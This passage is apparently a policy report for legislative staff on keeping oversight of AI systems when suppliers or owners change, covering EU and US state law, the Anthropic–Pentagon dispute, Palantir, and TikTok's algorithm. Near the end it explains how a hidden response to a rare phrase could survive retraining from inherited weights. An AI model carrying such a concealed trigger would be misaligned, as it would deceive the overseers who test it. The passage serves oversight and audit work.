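The European Commission expects few modifications to pass the threshold today and calls such cases exceptional in its *General FAQ*. The original developer will therefore usually remain the legal provider of a fine-tuned model, even if the fine-tuning caused the behaviour that worries a committee. The rules for high-risk systems apply separately, so a company that lightly fine-tunes a general model to score benefit claims may have no duties as a model provider but still have all the duties of a high-risk system provider.

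The guidelines are less helpful when a company buys a finished model and changes nothing. Their examples include a developer, a company that commissions a model, a consortium and a website that hosts a model, but not a buyer. The Act's definition of a provider doesn't settle whether the buyer becomes one, because the buyer neither developed the model nor had it developed. Under Article 25, a company that puts its name on an existing high-risk system becomes its provider, but there is no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. A committee that hears of such a sale should ask the Commission which company it now regards as the provider.

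### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

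SB 53 has no clause on transfers. A company that buys a finished model hasn't trained it, so on the most natural reading the buyer isn't a frontier developer. The seller still is, but it has to report incidents involving "its" models, and after the sale it can argue that the model belongs to somebody else. If that argument succeeds, neither company may have to report an incident involving the model.

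Fine-tuning a purchased model would bring the buyer under SB 53 only if the buyer's own training were large enough. For example, a buyer that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to modify the largest model in the table would pass the 4 × 10²⁵ threshold for becoming its provider in the EU, but would remain below California's threshold of 10²⁶. A regulator could argue that the buyer inherits the earlier total, because SB 53's definition of a frontier model counts later modifications together with the original training run. However, its definition of a developer refers to the computing power that person used.

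Changes of ownership can also affect whether a developer meets the revenue test. A small developer that joins a large group could owe the fuller set of duties from the following year, and one that leaves could stop owing them, though its models stay the same.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 directly addresses sales. A person who receives full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, becomes the responsible developer if the seller keeps none of those rights. This successor clause is narrow, because a seller who kept even one right would remain responsible and the buyer would owe nothing.

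Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders to amend it. The 2026 amendments rewrote the definitions to follow California's more closely, and the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The buyer clause may not have survived, because it was part of a definition that the amendments replaced. A clerk should check the amended text, since many summaries still describe the 2025 version. If the clause is gone, New York has the same gap as California. The clerk should also check whether a developer must file anything new with the state when its ownership changes.

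### What reaches a legislature

Very little of this information goes to elected members. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The summary combines the incidents and removes the companies' names, so members can't tell whether any incident involved a model that had recently changed hands. A drop in the number may mean that companies had fewer incidents or that a model passed to an owner the law doesn't cover. To find out which, a committee could ask the office how many developers are reporting and whether any has sold a model.

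Members may be able to get individual incident reports by asking, because SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to pass them to the legislature after considering the risks to trade secrets and public safety. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to report every year on whether the law's definitions need updating, which is a good opportunity to raise its lack of a clause on transfers.

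The European Commission's *Article 112* lists the reviews that the Commission must send to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. These reviews cover how the EU's AI Act is working, not individual companies.

| Due | Subject |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | High-risk areas, transparency rules and supervision, including regulators' resources and fines |
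| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement |

The European Commission's first annual review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), suggests that members may learn little about transfers from these reviews. It came out in May, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force, and covers the two lists but not who is responsible for a system. Most governments saw no need for changes, mainly because they had little experience of the rules, and the Commission said the short time since the Act's adoption limited its assessment.

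The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the review dates. The report due on 2 August 2028 must cover fines, and could in principle show whether any regulator had fined a company for refusing to hand over documents under Article 25. But by then the rules will have applied to listed uses for only eight months, and not at all to regulated products. The next report in that series is due in 2032. Members who want to know sooner should ask for figures on Article 25 in the 2029 evaluation, well in advance so that regulators have time to collect them.

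### A licence that transfers use but not ownership

A company can hand over nearly all practical control of a model without selling it. TikTok's American business, for instance, relies on a licensed algorithm. Suppose Alder licenses its fraud model to another company, Cedar, which runs it for five ministries and handles every complaint. Cedar would know when the model fails, even though Alder still owns it.

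In the EU, the result depends on details that perhaps no ministry has seen. If Cedar offers the system under its own name, it becomes the provider, subject to the contract between the two companies. If it keeps Alder's name and makes no substantial change, Alder remains the provider, though it may not learn of the errors.

A licence can also shift duties for the underlying model. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer supplies a general-purpose model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, a customer who builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider. The customer would then have to document training it didn't carry out.

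In California the duties stay with the developer that trained the model. They would also stay with the developer under New York's original clause, because a licensor keeps its rights. A company therefore remains legally responsible, but the 15 days for reporting an incident run from its discovery, which may come late if the licensee stays silent. A public body can reduce this problem by requiring the licensee to report serious errors to both the developer and the ministry within a fixed time. A committee should ask to see the reporting clause before the licence starts.

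### Released weights with no single successor

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. Thousands of organisations may hold copies. If the developer closes or stops supporting the model, there is no buyer to name as its successor, and withdrawing the original download doesn't remove the copies.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer who releases the weights is the provider, not the website that hosts them. People who download the model become providers only if they modify it heavily. But the developer may have few duties, because the Act exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from the documentation duties and, if the developer is outside the EU, from the duty to appoint a representative there. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

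The exemption depends on the licence terms as well as on whether the model can be downloaded. A model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires large users to buy a separate licence, or if users must pay for access. A new owner who bought the developer and started charging for the model could therefore take on duties that the previous owner never had, although people would still have the earlier free copies.

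Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and access it needs. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Read literally, this requires a company that builds a benefits system on a downloaded general-purpose model to have a written agreement with the model's developer, who may not know that the company exists. The Omnibus did not extend the exemption to general-purpose models, and it made breaches of the requirement subject to fines. Regulators will have to decide whether a standard licence is enough.

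If there is no successor to question, a committee should focus on the organisation that put the model into public service. That organisation chose the version and the task, and if the use is high-risk, the law will generally treat it or its contractor as the system's provider. Before adopting a released model, a ministry should save its own copies of the weights, licence and published training summary, because they may disappear from the developer's website.

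### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people chat with AI companions, had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it when it announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million. A court still has to approve the sale.

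According to the company's announcement, the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The objections may have contributed to this exclusion, though the company hasn't attributed it to them. The announcement doesn't specify what will happen to the excluded data. Deleting it would protect the children's privacy but could destroy evidence of how the service treated them.

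Under section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a court can let a buyer take a bankrupt company's assets free of many claims against that company. People suing over past harm may then have to seek payment from whatever money the old company has left, alongside its other creditors, rather than from the buyer.

Personal data has some extra protection. If a company's privacy policy promised not to pass data to outsiders, the company can sell the data only in line with that policy or after a hearing, with an independent ombudsman advising the court on consumers' privacy. The ombudsman reports to a judge, not to a legislature, but the report usually becomes part of the court file, which makes the file a good place for committee staff to start.

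SB 53 would probably not have helped, because Character.AI was almost certainly too small to meet its thresholds. Another Californian law, SB 243, fits the service better. It regulates whoever operates a companion chatbot for users in the state, so its duties should pass to the buyer without a successor clause. From July 2027, operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year.

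Even so, the first report, due in 2027, could have a gap. It covers 2026, and the old company ran the service for all or nearly all of that year. The law requires a count of the referrals "the operator" made, so the new owner could truthfully report none. California's legislature could close the gap by requiring the count for the platform, whoever ran it.

The sale isn't final, so legislators can still ask the attorneys general who objected to seek two conditions from the court. The buyer would have to receive and preserve the 2026 referral records, and an independent custodian would have to hold the minors' data under seal until the lawsuits and any official inquiries end.

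## Keeping access to evidence when a company runs the function or is replaced

When a company runs an AI function, the company or its cloud host usually holds the evidence of how the function worked. A committee can question the minister, and in many countries it can order a domestic company to produce papers. But an order cannot recover logs that the host has already deleted, and the contract probably determined when the host could delete them.

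The contract is between the ministry and the supplier, so any contractual right to see the supplier's records belongs to the ministry, not the committee, and a confidentiality clause may stop officials from passing them on. The contract therefore has to require the supplier to keep the evidence and hand it over, and allow the ministry to show it to the legislature and its auditors.

### What to ask for and where to write it

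In the fictional benefits ministry, Birch replaced Alder and a cloud company hosts the system. A committee would want the contracts with both companies to cover the following.

| Evidence | Who tends to hold it | What the contract should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of each score, and of staff decisions to override it | Cloud company | How long to keep them, with no deletion during an inquiry or lawsuit |
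| Test results | Supplier | Delivery with every new version, including failed tests |
| Access for audits | Supplier and cloud company | The audit office's right to inspect the system and run its own cases |
| Data, scores and settings | Ministry, supplier and cloud company, in different formats | The ministry's rights over them, and their return in a form another supplier can read |
| Witnesses | Supplier | Help from technical staff for a fixed time after the contract ends |
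| Subcontractors | Companies the ministry may never have heard of | A current list, and the same duties for each |
| Exit plan | Often nobody | Cost, timetable and a yearly update |

Logs need the most care because they disappear first. Suppose Alder's model flags a claim in May 2028 and the claimant's complaint reaches the committee in early 2030. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, so the ministry could lawfully have deleted the claim's log in November 2028. A better retention period would be the time limit for appeals plus the audit office's usual audit cycle. Keeping full claim files that long creates a privacy risk, but the ministry could delete the documents and keep the score, the model version and the reason for the decision.

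If Birch rents the cloud servers in its own name, the ministry has no contract with the host, and the logs may be lost when Birch closes the account. The ministry can avoid this by renting the servers itself and giving Birch access.

Witnesses are harder to secure, since Alder's engineers have little reason to help a customer that has replaced the company. The ministry could hold back part of the final payment until Alder has finished the handover and answered a set number of questions.

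A main contract can pass duties down to subcontractors. The US government does this when it bans a risky product, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). A standard purchasing clause requires contractors and all their subcontractors to check a federal database for new bans at least every three months. A company that finds it has used a banned product on a contract has three business days to report this and ten to send a plan for fixing it. A legislature could ask for a similar clause on keeping evidence.

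### Trade secrets and security

Suppliers have fair reasons to resist disclosure. A model's settings and training methods may be most of what a small company owns, and a committee that published them would help the company's competitors. Publishing a fraud model's test results would also help fraudsters.

A committee can get most of what it needs without the code. Auditors can run a thousand old claims through the system and compare the scores with the final decisions without seeing how the model works. If the committee needs to see more, the usual options are a closed session, a reading room where members can look at documents but not copy them, and auditors with security clearance. The Dutch government used a reading room when it let members read the Solvinity security analysis in confidence.

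Few auditors have both security clearance and the right technical skills, and if the department grants the clearances, it can delay an awkward audit. Because members can't repeat what they learn in confidence, the auditors should at least publish a short conclusion and state whether they saw everything they asked for. The contract should also name someone other than the supplier to decide disputes over what counts as a trade secret.

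Sometimes the government itself can't see inside the system. Toh describes a memo by the US Army's chief technology officer about a battlefield communications system that Anduril, Palantir and other companies were building. The memo called the system a "black box" and found that the Army couldn't control who had access to what. The Army later said it had mitigated the problems.

### Why section 6602 doesn't bind

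In section 6602 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the US intelligence agencies to develop model contract terms on rights over technical data, reducing dependence on a supplier's proprietary information, and interoperability with other suppliers' products. An agency that secured all three would find it easier to replace a supplier.

But the section only requires the agencies to write the terms. As Toh points out, it doesn't require anyone to put them in a contract. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a small supplier may be unable to accept every standard term. However, only a few companies can build the most advanced models, so agencies are likely to concede terms in the contracts where those terms matter most. Congress could keep the flexibility but require an agency to tell the intelligence committees in writing which terms it left out and why.

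The three subjects would also help agencies more than Congress, since none of them gives a committee or an auditor a right to see anything. Another part of section 6602 may be more useful to members. It requires agency heads to track and evaluate the performance of the AI they buy, including its safety and lawfulness, and the intelligence committees can ask for those evaluations.

Other parts of the act reduce the evidence available. Contractors on some defence contracts must give the government certified data on their costs. The act raises the contract-value threshold for this requirement from $2 million to $10 million and exempts "nontraditional" contractors, a category that Toh expects to include many technology firms. Someone auditing a $6 million AI contract may therefore have no certified cost data to check.

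### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The Pentagon can make a contract term compulsory. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was then the only company whose AI could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, and its terms prohibited some lawful uses.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that in July 2025 the CDAO awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove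 every restriction. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in one of the later court cases, argues that officials who answer to the public, not companies seeking profit, should set the terms of war.

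Both sides were arguing about limits that nobody outside the Pentagon and its contractors could check. According to the court, the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores. If a committee had asked Anthropic in 2025 whether the Pentagon was respecting the ban on mass surveillance, Anthropic could not have answered from its own records. The committee would have had to ask the Pentagon for the risk scores and logs.

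### What the March 2026 notice told Congress

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for foreign adversaries, and signed the formal decision on 3 March.

Congress received official notice after the public had heard the news. Hegseth sent the notice to the leaders of both chambers and several committees, including appropriations, armed services, intelligence, and energy and commerce (Tiron, 2026, *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*). He wrote that Anthropic's products presented a significant risk, that restrictions on their use endangered national security, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

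Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces, one of the two laws Hegseth used, requires more than that last statement. The secretary must tell the committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. The California court found that his six identical letters to committees did not discuss this, and that nothing else in the record showed the department had considered any such measures. It refused to treat the omission as harmless. Although Congress had not asked for more, the court added, that did not show what Congress would have done if Hegseth had briefed it properly. A clerk who receives a notice with a required part missing should still write back the same week, so that nobody can later cite the committee's silence.

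The department also skipped an internal check because work had moved between its offices. Its rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He explained that his office had taken over AI risk assessments after reorganisations in 2025. The court held that Michael's assessment broke the rules, which nobody had amended.

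Members would have learned little about what came next even from a complete notice, because its required contents concern the departing supplier. Congress could also require the notice to list the functions affected, the replacement supplier, and any limits on use that will end with the old contract.

Because the Pentagon used the special laws, these committees at least received a notice. An article in Lawfare argues that the Pentagon could have dropped Anthropic through ordinary purchasing powers, by ending its contracts, declining to renew them or telling contractors not to use Claude on particular projects. That would have been fairer to the company, but Hegseth would probably not have had to notify the committees.

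### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
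| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, 2–1 for the Pentagon |

The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that section 3252 applies to covert sabotage, not to open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The evidence included an email, sent the day after the designation, in which Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

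The Washington court read the other law more broadly. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to do certain tasks, and that its motive didn't matter. The judges saw a contract dispute and found no causal link to the company's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful terms that officials disliked.

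The two courts also relied on different accounts of the same facts. The Washington court's majority accepted as evidence that Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California order records that the refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that before the designation Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the operation. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the Washington court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could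 in theory send updates.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

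Unless that happens, suppliers have a strong reason not to insist on their own limits. Legislators who had counted on a company's conditions to restrain the military can expect fewer such conditions.

### The six-month changeover

Two days after the designation, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the Maven Smart System had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

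In October, after the BBC asked about claims that staff were still using Claude widely, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several people told the BBC that Claude had been used the week before for intelligence work and in operations against Iran (report carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, and Michael was defending his own policy. A dated record of which model each system was using would settle the question, and the armed services committees could ask for one.

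They could also ask for an inventory of the functions that depended on the company. A review of each system that used Claude would have given Congress this information, but the Washington court accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review. The reports that contractors had to file within three business days could partly replace the review, if the Pentagon has kept them and gathers them in one place.

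Carrying out a removal order can also destroy evidence. Anthropic's deployed models don't change by themselves, so investigators could test a sealed copy of an old version years later to check how it behaved in a disputed operation. If technicians delete the model, the prompts and the risk scores together, investigators will have little besides the finished intelligence reports. Before the removal deadline, a committee should ask in writing for a copy of each version and its logs to be kept, and check that the licence allows it.

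Congress can still question Anthropic, which continues to sell to the government. Civilian agencies, courts and Congress can buy Claude at a discount under an agreement announced on 27 October, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Because the Pentagon has blacklisted Anthropic, a Claude-based function that moved there from a civilian agency would have to change models at the same time.

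### What the successors agreed to

OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's announcement. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

OpenAI has published parts of its terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, and reports cover the amendments that followed.

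| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Permitted uses under a usage policy | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Who can check | Pentagon and its contractors | OpenAI too, through safeguards it runs |
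| Where the model runs | Partner companies' platforms, including classified ones | Cloud only, not on devices in the field |

The surveillance limit largely survived, in different words. OpenAI added the explicit wording within days, after criticism of the original announcement, according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. The qualifier "intentional" matters because a system that sifts bulk data can collect a lot about Americans without anyone intending it. The National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*.

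The limit on weapons changed more. *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, flatly rules out using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. Members should check whether the signed contract refers to the directive as it stood in February or to whichever version is in force. If it refers to the version in force, loosening the directive would also loosen the contract.

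The Pentagon's new arrangement with OpenAI may improve a committee's access to evidence. OpenAI runs automatic classifiers that look for forbidden uses, so the committee would have a second source of evidence besides the Pentagon. The committee would need to ask what OpenAI must do when a classifier finds something, and whether the company may tell Congress. The classifiers would presumably stop monitoring the Pentagon's use if it dropped OpenAI as it dropped Anthropic.

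Hegseth's January order presumably put the "any lawful use" wording into the contracts with Google, xAI and the others. Their other terms may differ, so the rules for a task could change when an officer selects a different supplier's model. The committees should ask for all the contracts and compare them clause by clause.

AFPI's argument about accountability is good, but it supports legislation as much as it supports the Pentagon. Voters did not choose Anthropic's or OpenAI's limits, and either company could privately agree to change them. If Congress wants a ban on mass surveillance with AI to last, it has to pass one that applies to the function, regardless of who supplies the model. The Senate's proposal to write the review of autonomous weapons into law would do part of this.

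### Palantir's NHS contract

In June 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the British government to prepare to replace Palantir as supplier of the health service's Federated Data Platform before any dispute forced it to. The committee recommended using the February 2027 break clause in Palantir's contract and publishing a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. It said the replacement should be built in-house or come from a UK-owned company based in the UK.

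The exit plan is the most useful of these for oversight. Unless the cost of a change is published, ministers can call it too expensive and nobody can contradict them. A plan published on 31 December would leave MPs only one to two months to examine it before the break clause. A committee also needs to know how much notice the clause requires. Moving the hosting of the Dutch login service, a much simpler job, should take 6 to 12 months, so Palantir would probably have to keep running the platform for some time after the government decided to leave.

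The committee also asked what access Palantir has to patient data, what law allows it, who authorised it and when, and whether the government consulted the information commissioner. A clerk could ask any supplier's customer the same questions, and the answers would be useful even if Palantir stayed.

Ministers have left open whether they will use the clause. Keeping the contract would avoid the risks to patients of replacing a platform that hospitals already use, and an in-house team might do worse. The preference for British ownership is separate from oversight, because a British supplier with a poor contract could be just as hard to examine. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, told Computer Weekly that select committees "shine a light; they don't drive change" and expected few of the recommendations to become policy.

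If no costed plan has appeared by 31 December, the committee can call the health department's officials in January, while the break clause can still be used.

### The UK cloud inquiry

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has examined suppliers almost entirely in secret. It opened its cloud inquiry in May 2021, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, received the closed report on 5 January 2026. The government sent a closed response on 6 March. Starmer announced both dates in a written statement on 9 March, reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

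Secrecy makes some kinds of scrutiny possible. Members with access to classified material can ask an intelligence agency which company hosts its data, what would happen if the service failed, and whether a foreign government could demand access. Publishing the answers would help an attacker, and officials would be less frank if they expected publication. The government also had to respond formally, and did so in 60 days, the usual limit for replying to an ordinary select committee.

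The public can check very little of this. In his statement, Starmer thanks the committee and gives the dates, but he doesn't describe any finding or recommendation, or say whether the government accepted any. Outsiders can't tell whether the inquiry covered AI models running in the cloud, whether evidence gathered in 2021 still described the systems in use by 2026, or whether the report was worth the wait. The delay was due in large part to the committee's shortage of staff.

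The committee could publish a little more without helping an attacker. It could say how many recommendations it made, how many the government accepted, and when it will check that officials have carried them out. It could also say whether its members had seen the hosting contracts or only the agencies' descriptions of them.

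## Testing whether control has passed, with TikTok's algorithm as the example

A committee can read every contract and still not know who controls an AI function after a transfer, because a new company may own the servers and employ the staff while the previous developer still writes the software. Whoever controls a system can decide what it does next and stop others from changing it.

TikTok's AI function is the algorithm that chooses which videos each person sees. The US president has declared that the American app is no longer under Chinese control, and members of Congress have spent more than a year trying to check whether that is true.

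### Eight questions about control

The same questions work for government and private systems. The right-hand column lists the kind of answer that companies and ministers tend to give.

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the intellectual property? | The licence or sale contract, including who can end it | The brand on the product |
| Who writes the updates? | A log of code changes, with each author's employer | "We operate the system" |
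| Who retrains it, and on what data? | Training records, including the weights it started from | "The data stays here" |
| Who hosts it? | The hosting contract and a list of people with administrator access | The location of the servers |
| Who can inspect the code? | Inspection reports on the version that is running | A right to inspect |
| Who appoints the directors? | The shareholders' agreement, including vetoes | Share percentages |
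| Who can switch it off? | A dated trial | A job title |
| Who audits the auditor? | The names of whoever picks, pays and can dismiss the auditor | A certificate |

Inspecting code proves little if the servers are running a different version. Auditors can build the program themselves from the code they reviewed and compare the result with the copy on the servers.

The new operator must be able to stop the system, and to keep it running if the old developer withdraws. One way to test this is to cut every connection to the old developer for a month and record what breaks. In the benefits example, Birch would pass easily because it brought its own model. If Birch had licensed Alder's model instead, it might host and run the system but still have to wait for Alder to fix a fault.

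### What the 2024 law requires

In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act as part of *118th Congress Public Law 50*. The Act bans app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating an app that a foreign adversary controls, and it names TikTok and its Chinese developer, ByteDance. The ban took effect for TikTok on 19 January 2025. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each American user, or $1 trillion for an app with 200 million American users.

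The ban ends if the owner carries out a "qualified divestiture". For a deal to qualify, the president must determine, after a process involving several agencies, that it meets both of these conditions:

- **No foreign control.** A company fails if it is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, if people or companies based there together own at least 20% of it, directly or indirectly, or if it is subject to their direction or control.
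- **No operational relationship.** The deal must rule out any such relationship between the American operations and former affiliates that a foreign adversary still controls, "including any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". It must also rule out agreements to share data.

An ordinary sale could meet the ownership condition but fail the other one, for example if the seller kept maintaining the software. The law doesn't specify what evidence the president needs, and it doesn't mention code inspections or audits.

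The law also extends the ban to any successor of ByteDance or TikTok that a foreign adversary controls. Whether the ban still applies after the app moves to a new company therefore depends largely on the president's view of who controls that company.

### The deal of January 2026

President Trump delayed enforcement four times. On 25 September 2025 he signed *Executive Order 14352* (White House, 2025), which found that a planned joint venture would be a qualified divestiture. ByteDance completed the deal on 22 January 2026, 368 days after the ban took effect.

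Three managing investors each hold 15% of the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture: the cloud company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, according to *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. That leaves 35.1% for smaller investors, including the family office of Michael Dell, founder of the computer company Dell.

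ByteDance's 19.9% stake is just below the legal limit of 20%. Because the law adds up direct and indirect holdings, Chinese investors with a tiny share in one of the other owners could bring the total to that limit. A committee should ask who is behind each investor and whether any of those people also own shares in ByteDance.

The venture has a seven-member board with an American majority. ByteDance chooses one director, and the plan the White House described in September 2025 kept that director out of security matters.

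Oracle is a part-owner and hosts American users' data and the recommendation algorithm in its cloud. In a December 2025 memo to staff, TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, also described Oracle as the security partner that would audit compliance with the deal's security terms.

| Question | Public answer | Still to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | ByteDance reportedly licenses a copy of the algorithm | Terms of the licence, and who can end it |
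| Updates | The venture | Whether it still takes new code from ByteDance |
| Retraining | The venture, on American users' data | Whether it started from ByteDance's weights |
| Hosting | Oracle | Who has administrator access |
| Code inspection | The venture and Oracle | Whether they check the version that is running |
| Directors | Seven, of whom ByteDance picks one | Any vetoes for ByteDance as a shareholder |
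| Switching off | The venture, and Oracle as host | Whether the app could run without ByteDance |
| Audits | Oracle, plus outside experts on data security | Who checks Oracle |

Oracle has a commercial reason to keep ByteDance out of its systems. But it would lose money by reporting a serious breach, since it owns part of the business and earns fees from hosting it. If the deal turned out not to qualify, Oracle could face the penalties for hosting a banned app.

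Outside experts will audit and certify the venture's privacy and security programme against standards such as ISO 27001, according to the announcement published by Silver Lake. Those standards cover how a company protects information, so an auditor could certify the programme in full without examining whether the feed favours any government's views.

### What retraining changes and what it leaves

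The venture has promised to "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on American data. The effect depends on which parts it retrains, because a feed like TikTok's works in stages. Software first picks a few thousand candidates from millions of videos. A trained model then predicts what the viewer would do with each one, such as watch it to the end or comment. A formula turns those predictions into a score, and rules remove banned videos or stop one creator from filling the feed.

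In 2021 the *New York Times* used a leaked document to describe TikTok's formula. The formula multiplied each predicted action by a set value and added up the results. Suppose a like is worth 10 points, a comment 20 and each second of watching 1. The model predicts that a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a cooking clip and a 1% chance of commenting on it, and will watch for 20 seconds. The clip scores 0.10 × 10 + 0.01 × 20 + 20 × 1 = 21.2. For a political clip the predictions are 6%, 8% and 15 seconds, so it scores 17.2.

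| Change | Cooking clip | Political clip | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 17.2 | Cooking |
| Retraining raises the predicted chance of a comment on the political clip from 8% to 12% | 21.2 | 18.0 | Cooking |
| No retraining, but a comment is now worth 100 points | 22.0 | 23.6 | Political |

Retraining changes the predictions but not the value of a comment, the choice of candidates or the rules for removing videos, which people set in code. In this invented example, editing one number promotes the political clip, and training records would not show the edit. A committee should therefore ask for a history of the formula's values as well as the training records.

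The effect of retraining also depends on the weights it starts from. Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors on the examples it sees. If the venture started with ByteDance's weights, the parts that deal with common American videos would change quickly. A hidden response to a rare phrase could survive, because few examples would contain the phrase and so few steps would correct it. Training from random weights would remove such a response. The public announcement of retraining could refer to either method.

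A model trained on American data can also reproduce the old algorithm's patterns, because users can only like what the feed has shown them. If the old algorithm rarely showed clips on some subject, the logs contain few examples of Americans enjoying them, and the new model may keep ranking them low. The venture could correct for this by showing a small share of videos at random and training on users' responses.

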